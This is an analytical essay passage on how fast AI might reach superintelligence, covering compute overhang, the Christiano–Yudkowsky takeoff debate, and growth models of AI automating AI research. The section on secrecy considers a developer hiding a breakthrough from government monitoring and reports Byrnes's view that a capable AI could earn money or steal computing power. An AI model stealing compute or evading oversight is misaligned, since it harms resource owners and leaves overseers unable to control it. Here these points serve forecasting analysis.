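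Bostrom doubts that a faster connection to a computer would raise intelligence much, because the brain is probably limited in other ways. For example, LeCun's estimate of what a four-year-old has seen comes to nearly 2 megabytes per waking second. Reading at 250 words a minute takes in about 25 bits a second, at the usual estimate of one bit per letter. The eyes already deliver hundreds of thousands of times more data than a reader absorbs as text, so a wider channel would not help the reader understand the page.

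Output has a similar limit. If a researcher spent, say, 10% of the day typing and the rest thinking, an implant that made typing instantaneous would raise output by only about 11%. Implants also wouldn't let people simply download knowledge from each other. Computers can exchange files because they share formats, but each brain represents concepts in its own way. Software can learn one person's patterns of brain activity for moving the mouth because researchers know which sentence the person is trying to say, but they have no equivalent reference for decoding someone's understanding of chemistry.

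Musk and others who want closer coupling with AI reply that the brain does not need to think faster if a machine does much of the thinking. They argue that people exchange information with computers so slowly that they will lose track of what AI is doing, and that a direct link would let them keep guiding it. This is a better argument for control than for a separate route to superintelligence. The link would be valuable only once the AI was very capable, and most of the combined intelligence would then be the AI's. A two-way link would also give a badly designed AI more influence over the person.

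### Networks and organisations

An aircraft manufacturer can design an airliner, which no single person could do in a lifetime. Its engineers work in parallel, specialise, and keep records that outlast them. Members of a scientific community also check each other's work for mistakes. Such groups can already solve a far wider range of problems than any individual.

To meet Bostrom's definition, however, an organisation would also have to greatly outperform its best members at tasks that do not divide well, such as chess. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move with advice from strong young players. A group can let its best player choose every move, but then it plays only as well as that player. Much the same is true of writing a novel or finding the central idea of a proof.

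Size alone would not achieve this, since larger groups spend more effort on coordination. Ten people form 45 pairs who may need to talk, and a thousand people form 499,500. Bostrom lists remedies, including better communication channels, incentives that match the group's goals, less bureaucratic failure and better ways of pooling information. He also suggests that the internet might one day become superintelligent. Past improvements such as writing, printing and currency made groups much more capable, but they spread over generations. If productivity grows by 2% a year, it takes about 35 years to double and 116 to grow tenfold.

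One participant in the reading group thought organisations probably could not become much more intelligent. Another answered that there is no upper limit to the intelligence of a team of people with ever better AI, because the people would cover whatever the AI did badly. Someone replied that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI. This seems right for any large gain in the near future, though the people might still matter for deciding the organisation's purpose.

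### Sudden gains and effects on the machine routes

Of these routes, only iterated selection could raise human ability both greatly and abruptly. One generation might differ from its parents more than any earlier generation did. The world would still have about two decades of warning from the first births, unless a project kept the children secret. Implants and institutions are likely to improve in small steps. An organisation could suddenly become much more capable by adopting a powerful new AI system, but the AI would be the cause of the sudden gain.

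Modest gains in intelligence could still speed up research, because a small shift in the average has a large effect on the extremes. If every child gained 7 IQ points, the share scoring above 145 would rise about fourfold, from 0.13% to 0.57%. Branwen doubts that more than about 10% of Americans would ever use in vitro fertilisation, and if 10% did, the number above 145 would rise by about a third. Some of these people would presumably work on AI or emulation. Better organisation could help sooner, especially with emulation, which needs thousands of microscopes and much coordinated labour. Implants would contribute less, because even 1,024 electrodes sample only a tiny fraction of the brain's 86 billion neurons.

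In The Conversation, Bostrom favours enhancement even though it would bring machine superintelligence sooner, because he would prefer more competent people to manage the transition. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute was less sure. Its *New Paper* (2013) suggests that iterated selection might be the only form of human enhancement, apart from emulation, powerful enough to change the odds of a good outcome. Iterated selection might worsen those odds, since many researchers can divide up the work of building AI more easily than the work of making it safe.

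The forum post *Biological superintelligence a solution to AI safety* proposes using weaker AI to speed up biological research, so that biological superintelligence arrives before machine superintelligence. But even if AI removed every delay in the laboratory, the enhanced children would still have to grow up, so the plan works only if AI stays below human level for another twenty years or more.

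## How one new idea could cause a sudden jump

Enhanced children need two decades to grow up, and scanning a human brain would take an industry. A better learning algorithm might need only a programmer and a few computers. Several writers have argued that such an algorithm could take AI from unimpressive to superhuman before most people had heard of it. Their argument runs as follows:

1. General intelligence rests on a few ideas about how to learn. Yudkowsky defended this view in 2008, and Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects someone to discover a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack.
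2. A system that lacks one of these ideas looks weak, however good its other parts are. Bostrom suggested in *Superintelligence* that if programmers went without one key insight for a long time, AI might then leap from below human level to far above it.
3. Hardware for the complete method is already plentiful when the missing idea arrives. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, worked out what follows if software takes longer than hardware.
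4. A small team can build the system quickly once it has the idea. Byrnes guesses that the step from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research. The scenario *AI 2027*, he notes, assumes millions of person-years for the same step.
5. AI therefore becomes superhuman before most outsiders notice.

In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance falls sharply while effort stays the same. AI doesn't have to improve itself for this to happen. Yudkowsky emphasized self-improvement, but Byrnes thinks it would only shorten an already short process.

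The conclusion needs all four premises. If incomplete systems are already useful, people will expect the complete one. Without spare hardware, the discovery yields a single slow and expensive machine. If construction takes thousands of person-years, rivals and governments have time to react.

### Computing power that waits for an idea

Shulman and Sandberg began with an argument that the roboticist Hans Moravec and others had used to predict human-level AI before 2060. The argument was that processors more powerful than the brain would soon be cheap, and that the software would follow within about two decades. Critics replied that people could have fast processors and still not know how to write the software.

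Shulman and Sandberg pointed out that a delay in the software would make AI's arrival more abrupt. In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg (2010) argues that if software arrives last, there will already be spare hardware to run copies of the first human-level AI, whereas if hardware arrives last, there will be little to spare. Salamon (2011) makes the same point about late software. Sandberg later reasoned in much the same way about emulation.

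An intelligence explosion could be both late and smooth, although Sandberg concluded that nobody could easily make a coherent case for one. If dozens of ideas are missing, each will put some of the spare hardware to use when it arrives, and AI will improve in many moderate steps. Sandberg's evidence that ideas are the bottleneck is also weaker than it was in 2010, when he could point out that hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970 without a comparable gain in machine intelligence. Since then, neural networks of a kind known for decades have become far more capable, largely because developers gave them more computation.

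The size of the overhang depends on how much computation intelligence needs. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods, such as adding up the operations needed to imitate neurons and synapses, scaling up from artificial models of the retina and visual cortex, and using the brain's energy supply to set an upper limit. He thinks it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as a brain. He finds anything from 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> plausible, and thinks there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10<sup>21</sup> is needed. All these figures assume the right software, which he warns may be very hard to create.

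An H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s at the reduced precision common in AI. A cluster of 200,000 H100s could therefore run at most about 200,000 brain-equivalents using an efficient method, but only about ten detailed emulations, at 20,000 chips each. If Carlsmith's central estimate is ten times too low, the number of brain-equivalents falls to 20,000, and if it is ten times too high, the number rises to 2 million. If one brain-equivalent needs 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s, the whole cluster would run just one, at a fifth of human speed.

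Carlsmith sets memory aside, but it could matter more than computation. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. The table shows how many copies 200,000 H100s could run at human speed, depending on how much memory and computation each copy needs.

| Memory per copy | 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s | 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s | 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 gigabytes | 2,000,000 | 200,000 | 20,000 |
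| 80 gigabytes | 200,000 | 200,000 | 20,000 |
| 800 gigabytes | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 170 terabytes | 94 | 94 | 94 |

A leading AI model takes up roughly as much memory as the 800-gigabyte case, and 170 terabytes is one byte for each of the brain's synapses. Copies of a language model can save a great deal of memory by sharing one set of parameters, but copies that kept learning from different experiences could not, because their parameters would soon diverge. So the overhang is enormous only if the new method is both efficient and much more compact than the brain. At one byte per synapse, the cluster would run only about nine times as many copies of the AI as brain emulations. Those copies would have spare computing power and might think faster than people, depending on how often the method has to read its whole memory. An H100 can read all of its memory about 40 times a second.

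Someone first has to train the system, which takes far more computation than running it. Byrnes thinks a single gaming graphics card could do the training too, with 1,000 times less computation than OpenAI used for GPT-4. That would be about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, which ten H100s at full speed would finish in about 23 days for about $11,000. He bases this guess on his views about what the brain computes, and he doesn't defend it in the post. A commenter under *Foom & Doom 1* uses a higher figure, 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, for what a person's brain does in a lifetime, and puts the 2025 price of that much computation at about $200,000. Thousands of organisations could afford either sum.

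### Evidence that a few ideas are enough

Three pieces of evidence come up again and again: chimpanzees, the genome and the game of Go.

Humans and chimpanzees diverged about six or seven million years ago, a short time for evolution, and their brains have the same main parts. Yet only humans invented farming, science and rockets. *Foom & Doom 1* adds that they did this with one brain design that evolved for life on the savannah. *MIRI Conversations*, an account of the dispute between Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes the inference that intelligence has some "secret sauce", and that progress comes quickly once it is in place.

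Christiano gives the comparison some weight, but objects that evolution did not select chimpanzees for technological ability. If nothing selects for an ability, it can stay far below what the brain could support, then improve very fast once selection begins to favour it. AI developers constantly select for useful abilities, so fewer such gains should remain. Scale also explains part of the gap between humans and chimpanzees, since a human brain has about three times as many neurons. Most of what separates an engineer from a chimpanzee is knowledge that other people accumulated and passed on through language, and language models already have access to much of it.

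The genome limits how complicated the brain's design can be. It has about 3 billion letters at two bits each, or 750 megabytes for the whole body. Evolution can't have stored a separate program in the genome for every skill people learn. Byrnes thinks the essential part is smaller still, because the cortex (the brain's folded outer layer) repeats roughly the same circuit about 100 million times.

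But a short recipe can take a long time to find. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, replied under the post that a 30-page guide could explain much of how modern language models work, yet the ideas in it took many years to find. Another commenter pointed out that the genome has room for, say, twenty innovations. Evolution works by small changes, so each innovation must have been useful by itself, and researchers who found them one at a time would produce steadily better AIs. Someone answered that researchers may not find them in the order in which they evolved. Anyone who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Both points seem right, and we can't tell from the size of the genome which of them applies.

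AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, learned Go without any human games. It began with random moves and learned by playing against itself, about 4.9 million times in one version. By Greenblatt's reading of the published training curve, it rose from about the level of the world's thousandth-best player at hour 15 to somewhat above the best at hour 40. By then it had used less than three times as much computation as at hour 15. Byrnes expects brain-like AI to follow a similar pattern, with most of the work going into reaching the level of a skilled human and little more than extra training needed to go past it.

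Greenblatt thinks this curve exaggerates the speed. Progress within a single run depends on technical choices, such as using a network smaller than ideal, and he estimates that going from skilled to strongly superhuman would take 30 to 300 times the computation. Progress from one program to the next was slower still. Chess and Go programs spent many years between amateur and champion level, and DeepMind's earlier AlphaGo, which started from human games, had already beaten a champion. Hanson objected at the time that superhuman skill at one game is weak evidence about general intelligence. Go has fixed rules, a perfect simulator and an unambiguous winner, so a program can teach itself the game without learning how the world works.

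Language models offer a more relevant history. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, examined an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed well-known improvements from small models to measure each one's contribution. Together these improvements explained less than a 10-fold gain, and the team estimated that untested improvements explained less than another 10-fold, which leaves a factor of at least 220 to explain. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the same team's summary, attributes most of the total to improvements whose advantage grows with the amount of computation. The most important was the transformer, which replaced an older kind of network that read text one token at a time. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*,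 guesses that all other changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018 add up to less than a factor of ten.

An idea of this sort can look modest when someone first tries it, because its advantage may grow with scale. Suppose a new method halves the cost of a small experiment, and its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in computation. At a million times the scale, it costs 1/128 as much as the old method.

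The transformer is the best evidence that a single idea can account for most of a decade's progress. It also shows that such an idea need not cause a sudden jump. Google's researchers published it in 2017, and getting from there to ChatGPT took five years, far bigger computers and far more text.

### Many tools and much content

In the 2008 debate that MIRI published, Hanson rejected the idea that a few insights are decisive. He thought that a capable mind consists mainly of content, meaning a huge stock of facts, skills and specialised tools that takes a long time to build. In his view, improvements to the overall design matter little by comparison. He also expected AI projects to buy, sell and copy each other's tools, much as companies do now, so a project with one brilliant idea would still depend on others for the rest of what it needed. He admired Cyc, a project that since 1984 had paid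 people to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand.

Yudkowsky answered that the right mechanism would acquire the content for itself. He also doubted that projects with different designs could use each other's content, since knowledge that fits one kind of mind may be meaningless to another.

Language models have partly vindicated each of them. Their common sense wasn't typed in by hand but learned by a fairly simple and general method, as Yudkowsky would have expected. But the method learned it from trillions of words that people had written, and is of very little use without them. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that much of what forecasters count as better algorithms is better data, though he relies on experience rather than detailed measurements.

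The cost of training a model as good as GPT-2 fell about 600-fold, from about $43,000 in 2019 to $73 seven years later. Byrnes's rough guess is that this fall came from better data (a factor of 8), cheaper hardware (6), better learning algorithms (5) and tuning for particular chips (2.5).

Hanson's objection is weaker against a system that doesn't learn by imitating text. Byrnes expects the next kind of AI to work things out for itself, as deaf children in Nicaragua did when they created a new sign language without having one to copy. A language model trained on no grammatical text, he says, would never produce grammar. (A commenter cited a 2017 experiment in which small networks with a shared task did invent meaningful signals, so the contrast is less sharp than he suggests.)

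Such a system would still need facts it can't deduce, such as those of chemistry or company law. Byrnes accepts this, and says that his imagined superintelligence might know nothing about cryptocurrency when first asked and spend a day reading about it. Most of the content Hanson had in mind is already in libraries and on the internet, where a fast reader could absorb it. Unwritten knowledge, such as how a particular factory really runs, would take longer to learn.

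### Christiano's slightly worse version

Machine learning advanced much faster than emulation, and according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano took over from Hanson as the main defender of gradual progress. Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build it first. A slightly worse version of an incredibly intelligent AI would still be immensely valuable, and its owners would use it, transforming the economy and military power before the better version existed. The better version would arrive in a world that was already changing very fast. This argument doesn't depend on how many ideas intelligence needs.

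Christiano predicts a slow takeoff, meaning that there will be a complete four-year period in which world output doubles before the first one-year period in which it doubles. At 3% growth a year, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires 19% a year, so even his slow takeoff would be faster than any growth the world economy has ever had.

A comment apparently by Christiano under *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives a simple model of when the prediction holds. It assumes that AI can do everything people do, so total output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling happens when AI output grows from 100% to 300% of human output, which raises the total from two to four times human output. In the four years before that, AI output grew from about 1% to 100% of human output, which together with ordinary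 growth in human output had already doubled the total.

If AI output grew tenfold a year instead, the first one-year doubling would start when AI produced only 12.5% as much as people, with no four-year doubling before it. The commenter raised their estimate of the chance of such a fast takeoff from 30% to 40–50%. Astral Codex Ten reports that Christiano, the leading gradualist, gave it about a one-in-three chance.

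Yudkowsky replied that he expected the economy to grow at its ordinary pace until a sudden end (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He offered the Wright brothers' aeroplane and the nuclear pile, an early reactor, as technologies whose slightly worse versions were much less useful. In a pile, each fission sets off k further fissions on average. When k is below 1, one fission leads to a total of 1/(1 − k) fissions, which is 10 when k = 0.9 and 100 when k = 0.99. Above k = 1, the reaction grows until something stops it. Physicists built piles with k below 1 first, as Christiano would predict, but those piles had no economic value and did little to prepare the world.

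Christiano's argument therefore assumes that usefulness rises fairly smoothly with the quality of the design. This is true of most products but not of chain reactions. The aeroplane is a weaker example for Yudkowsky. The Wright brothers crossed a threshold in 1903, but their longest flight that year lasted under a minute, and cheap air travel took decades of further improvement.

### Byrnes's reply

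Byrnes concedes that a highly profitable technology seldom appears suddenly when people could have developed it years earlier. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and arguably nuclear chain reactions. Wheeled suitcases show that people can overlook a simple idea, but no large industry was looking for that one. Nuclear chain reactions depended on earlier discoveries in physics. Byrnes answers that AI may also depend on a discovery, not yet made, about learning.

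His main reply is that a slightly worse version of his new kind of AI would have no buyers. Language models became useful early because they imitate what people have written. A system that learns mostly from its own experience would start out as helpless as an infant, and it would have to surpass existing language models at something before anyone paid for it. He argues that by the time it could do intellectual work that language models can't, it would already have nearly everything it needed for superintelligence. He estimates that superintelligence would follow within two years at most, and it might follow within the same week, during a single training run.

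He also challenges gradualists to name the bottleneck that would make progress slow. It would have to keep a system below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, even though the system could already do impressive things. He can't think of one. If researchers did get stuck, they could draw on some 100,000 papers about how the brain works, which would suddenly make sense once someone understood the general principle.

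Greenblatt does name efficiency as a bottleneck. The first version of the new method might need 1,000 times as much computation as a brain. Closing that gap would take more than six years if efficiency improved 3-fold a year, or three years if it improved 10-fold. Meanwhile, the inefficient version would do valuable work on large clusters. Greenblatt expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody will use a far bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research.

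Byrnes thinks the inefficient period would be short, because researchers who work on a method soon come close to the best it can do. His evidence is that core learning algorithms have improved little since the transformer, though he acknowledges that he has never trained a language model. The NanoGPT speedrun is evidence against his view, since volunteers kept finding small improvements for more than two years. Some of those gains came from tuning for particular chips, which he counts separately, but the new method would also need tuning, which takes time.

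Greenblatt and Byrnes also disagree about whether developers could combine the new method with language models. Greenblatt expects them to combine the two as soon as there is any benefit, so the new method would first appear as a better language model. Byrnes expects imitation to interfere with the new method's learning. For example, when Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, she asks what he means. If a device in her brain made her repeat his words instead, she would learn less. But developers already train models by imitation first and then by trial and error, and each stage makes the other more useful. Unless there is a reason brain-like learning would be different, Greenblatt's expectation is safer.

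### A rich industry looking for the next idea

Byrnes argues that the missing idea could still be undiscovered despite all the money in AI. He compares asking why nobody has found it to asking why nobody has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859 that carries a $1 million prize. Some proofs take a very long time to find even though they look simple afterwards. He also points to the cortex, which runs a learning algorithm that nobody can write down, despite decades of work and billions of dollars.

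Researchers have developed several alternatives to the transformer, including RWKV, xLSTM and Mamba. A commenter under Byrnes's post observes that these match the transformer without clearly beating it, and infers that they share a limit and that most gains come from scale. Another commenter replied that the shared limit may belong to the whole approach. All of these networks learn to predict text by the same basic procedure, so we learn little about methods outside that family by trying many of them, even with heavy spending.

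Whether that spending makes a sudden jump more or less likely depends on how efficient the new method is when it first works. Suppose it needs 1,000 times the computing power of Carlsmith's central estimate. A cluster of 200,000 H100s could then run about 200 brain-equivalents, memory permitting, while a university laboratory could not run even one. A company with a very large computer would make the discovery early, and the method would be too expensive to spread quickly, so large clusters would make a sudden jump less likely. But if the method needs only Carlsmith's central estimate from the start, the same cluster could run about 200,000 brain-equivalents at once, and the chips already bought for language models would make the jump bigger.

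Large computers also help researchers notice ideas whose advantages grow with scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats this as moderate evidence that efforts to hold back algorithms will fail if computing power keeps growing. The same effect makes a surprise from such ideas less likely, since the companies with the largest clusters would tend to discover them gradually as the clusters grow.

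The missing piece might instead be an addition to language models. One commenter, who had worked on models of deeper brain structures, suspected that the cortex does much the same thing as a transformer and that AI lacks an equivalent of those deeper structures. If so, the first system to include one would start with everything today's models know, rather than having to learn from scratch, and could run in data centres already built for those models. It might jump further and faster than the brain-like system that Byrnes describes.

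The hardware a new method could use is also rarely idle. A company that switched its cluster to the new method would give up the income from its existing models. Hanson made the same point about emulated workers. The company would surely switch for a method worth 200,000 tireless researchers, but if the method only looked promising, managers would probably start with a small share of the chips, and the jump would come in stages.

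### Keeping a breakthrough secret

Byrnes expects superintelligence to arrive before anyone releases a weaker version. If training is cheap, the developers don't need revenue or investors, so they don't need to show anyone what they have. Engineers who prepare the current version for customers could instead be making the next one much better. Developers might also hold back out of concern for safety, or because they are still testing. Governments that monitor large data centres would see nothing unusual, because ten H100s are almost impossible to track.

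He thinks the researchers most likely to find a new method are those who experiment with toy models and publish openly. Publishing openly makes secrecy harder at the start but gives little warning, since few readers could tell the important paper from thousands of others. Once a group realised what it had and stopped publishing, the silence could be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from Western journals, and concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb.

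Large companies have trouble keeping such advances quiet. Press reports of an unusual advance in reasoning at OpenAI appeared in November 2023, ten months before the company released a preview of o1. The reports gave outsiders an early hint but did not reveal the method. Four months after the preview, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model and described how it had trained it. A lead of a few months is still long enough for the jump Byrnes describes, if he is right that two years is the upper limit.

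A small group could keep the secret more easily but would have trouble using the overhang. At $2 an hour per chip, 1,000 H100s cost about $17.5 million a year, which a start-up might raise without explaining much. Renting 200,000 would cost $3.5 billion a year, and an order of that size would attract attention. Byrnes answers that a sufficiently capable AI could earn the money or steal the computing power. This assumes that the first few copies are already far better than people at business or hacking. A large company would not need to rent anything, but hundreds of its employees would have to know why the chips had stopped serving customers.

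## How AI that improves AI could turn a gain into an explosion

In Good's argument, unlike Byrnes's, machines do the research, and an ordinary gain leads to an explosion if it speeds up the search for the next gain enough. Better AI speeds up research by adding to the workforce, but the remaining ideas tend to be harder to find, which slows it down. Economists had a model for weighing these effects long before anyone applied it to AI.

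### The growth model

Charles Jones published the model in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies. For AI, it describes how quickly algorithmic efficiency, A, improves:

dA/dt = δ L<sup>λ</sup> A<sup>1−β</sup>

L is the number of researchers, and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work or getting in each other's way. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make only about 1.5 times as much progress. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4 and the number of researchers stays the same, the percentage growth rate of A falls by about a quarter each time A doubles.

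A's growth rate stays constant only if the workforce, L, keeps growing. Specifically, λ times the growth rate of L must equal β times the growth rate of A, so A doubles λ/β times each time L doubles. This ratio is the returns to research effort, r. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, r is 1.5.

Now suppose that AI can do everything the human researchers do. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips, so L = C × A, where C is the computing power devoted to research. If C is fixed and people's own contribution is negligible, the equation becomes

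dA/dt = δ C<sup>λ</sup> A<sup>1+λ−β</sup>

The percentage growth rate is now proportional to A<sup>λ−β</sup>, so it rises with A if λ is greater than β, that is, if r is greater than 1. If r is exactly 1, progress stays exponential. If r is less than 1, progress slows even though machines do all the research, so full automation does not guarantee an explosion.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) derives the same equation but uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. With the values above, that exponent is 1.2, while the returns to research effort are 1.5. Both numbers cross 1 when λ equals β, but otherwise they usually differ.

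Suppose the first doubling of A takes six months. With λ − β = 0.2, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before:

| Doublings so far | Efficiency compared with the start | Months elapsed | Length of the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 months |
| 5 | 32 | 23.2 | 3 months |
| 10 | 1,024 | 34.8 | 1.5 months |
| 20 | about 1 million | 43.5 | 11 days |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 45.6 | 3 days |

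The doubling times never add up to more than about 46 months, however many doublings there are. The model has a vertical asymptote at that point, and efficiency passes every finite value before then. If λ and β swap values, r is 0.67 and each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last, so ten doublings take about ten years.

The acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β, so r alone doesn't determine the speed. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.2, r is still 1.5, but the asymptote moves to about 90 months.

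The model must stop matching reality before the asymptote. No program can do useful work with zero computation, so r must eventually fall below 1. Ord compares this with exponential growth, which often describes the early part of a process well but fails once something such as overcrowding sets in. The model could still be a good guide over many doublings. It is least reliable in the last year before the asymptote, when it predicts more progress than in all the years before.

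The model also describes an explosion of labour more than an explosion of intelligence. A is the number of researchers of a given ability that the chips can run, and a vast number of copies of GPT-2 would achieve very little. Ord regards the model as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making its successors smarter. But intelligence has no natural unit, so the choice of scale can determine whether progress appears to accelerate. Progress in computer chess, for example, is roughly linear in Elo rating but exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

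### Estimates of the returns to research effort

In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They had no yearly count of researchers in each field, so they counted published papers instead. They compared the growth in papers with existing estimates of how fast each field's software had become more efficient.

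Chan and colleagues' central estimates of r for three fields lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The estimate for language models is the highest, with a 90% interval from 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include values below 1, at which progress would fade.

Paper counts are a poor measure of research effort. The transformer, for instance, uses residual connections (shortcuts that carry a signal past a layer of the network), which draw heavily on computer vision research that a count of language papers leaves out. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than research in companies, so including more of it would raise r. Computing power also grew rapidly over the period the data cover, and some of the gains attributed to software may have depended on bigger computers, which would make the true r lower.

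Ho and Whitfill also estimated r without relying on papers. Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on computation about 3.7-fold, while language models became about 3 times more efficient to train each year. They give computation two-thirds of the weight, which makes r just under 1. The available evidence therefore isn't enough to tell which side of the threshold AI research is on.

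To see how fast an explosion might be, Chan and colleagues averaged the paper-based estimates, which gave λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. Better software now doubles training efficiency about every 4.5 months, so the next nine doublings would take about 17 months. Progress would then be more than ten times as fast as it is today. The calculation assumes that AI does all the research from the beginning, that r stays the same and that no other bottleneck appears.

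A λ of 1.40 is odd, because it means twice as many researchers make 2.6 times as much progress. Other writers treat 1 as the maximum, since the exponent is supposed to allow for wasted effort. With r unchanged, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months if λ is 1 and about three years if λ is 0.6. Both are still very fast, but the estimate of 1.5 years depends on λ as well as r.

The workforce could also grow abruptly when research is fully automated. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens a day. In one set of research tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours. If that is a researcher's daily output, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, assuming expert-level AI takes no more computing power to run than today's models.

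In the model with λ = 0.6, replacing 2,000 people with 20 million automated researchers would immediately make progress 250 times as fast. Ho and Whitfill object to this use of the model. Economists tested it on inputs that grew by a few per cent a year, and it sets no limit on how many people can usefully work at once. Even an infinite number of brilliant researchers could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for their experiments to finish.

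### Chips for experiments

If AI multiplies the researchers but not the chips, the pace depends on how well extra thought can replace extra experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computation, a company raises its computation per researcher by σ per cent. A value above 1 means that thought and computation can largely replace each other, and a value below 1 means that each is of limited use without the other. The condition for an explosion changes accordingly:

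| σ | What an explosion requires |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r above 1/(1 − γ), where γ is computation's share of the research input |
| Below 1 | β below 0, so that ideas get easier to find as they accumulate |

Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β implausible because human researchers alone would then be enough to cause an explosion. If σ is exactly 1 and computation makes up two-thirds of the input, r would have to exceed 3 for an explosion, and none of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates is close to that.

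Whitfill and Wu used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They related each company's computation per employee to salaries and the price of computation, and estimated σ at 2.58. As computation became much cheaper, the companies bought far more of it per employee. But tests on small models may be a poor guide to large ones. When Whitfill and Wu assumed that researchers need experiments near the size of the largest models, their estimate of σ was −0.10. Theory does not allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

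The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, and they have a serious gap. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for the split between research and training, from OpenAI in 2024, and assumed that computation for research was always a third of computation for training. The estimates of σ would still hold if the true ratio was different but constant, but both could be wrong if it changed over the decade.

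More efficient software might relieve the shortage. If it lets the same chips run twice as many experiments and researchers, both inputs double, and the condition is again that r exceeds 1. This doesn't help if useful experiments must grow with the largest models. Developers would use the more efficient software to train more capable models, and testing ideas at that level would need as many chips as before.

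Much therefore depends on what researchers can learn from small experiments. They already use small training runs to predict the results of large ones, and automated researchers might do this better. But ideas like the transformer are easy to miss this way because their advantage grows with scale.

A shortage of chips could also slow the loop without making it harmless. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a case in which σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, is about 0.83. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then speed up today's software progress about 30-fold, so a year's progress would take 12 days. If σ were 0.5, with equal weights on labour and compute, the maximum speed-up would be 2-fold.

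The amount of computation can also grow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) includes a second loop, in which better AI earns more money, which buys more chips. This loop is slower because factories and data centres take years to build, but it already operates inside individual companies.

### Data and stubborn tasks

AI research supplies much of its own data, because an agent can change a training program, run it and see whether the model learns faster. In biology, testing an idea may require a slow and expensive experiment. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish the narrow abilities that help improve algorithms from the broad abilities that most of the economy needs. The loop in which AI improves AI requires only the narrow ones, so it could produce systems that are extraordinarily good at making software efficient but mediocre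 at much else. Such systems would fall short of Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

The loop could also stall if AI is better at improving some parts of AI development than others. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process 100 times more efficient reduces the total computation to 50.5% of the original, so overall efficiency doesn't quite double. Some parts also have little room for improvement. If a routine already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, no researcher can make it more than twice as fast on that chip.

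For these reasons, Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the parts that AI has not improved hold back the rest. They think the biggest gains will probably come from work whose results take little compute to check, such as making finished models run faster. New network designs take more compute to judge because testing them may require a large training run.

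Tasks that are hard to automate would not necessarily prevent an explosion. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical result that fast enough automation can overcome such bottlenecks. The result covers both hardware and software research. Nobody has good data on which tasks will be hard to automate or how much they will matter.

### Generation time

Training a leading model can take three months or more, and researchers can't use it to design its successor until training is finished. The growth model ignores this delay and assumes that every improvement contributes to research immediately.

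Ord replaces the continuous process with a series of rounds. In each round, the current AI produces an improved successor, and the time this takes is the generation time. He proves that progress reaches a vertical asymptote only if, over infinitely many rounds, the generation times add up to a finite total and capability grows without limit.

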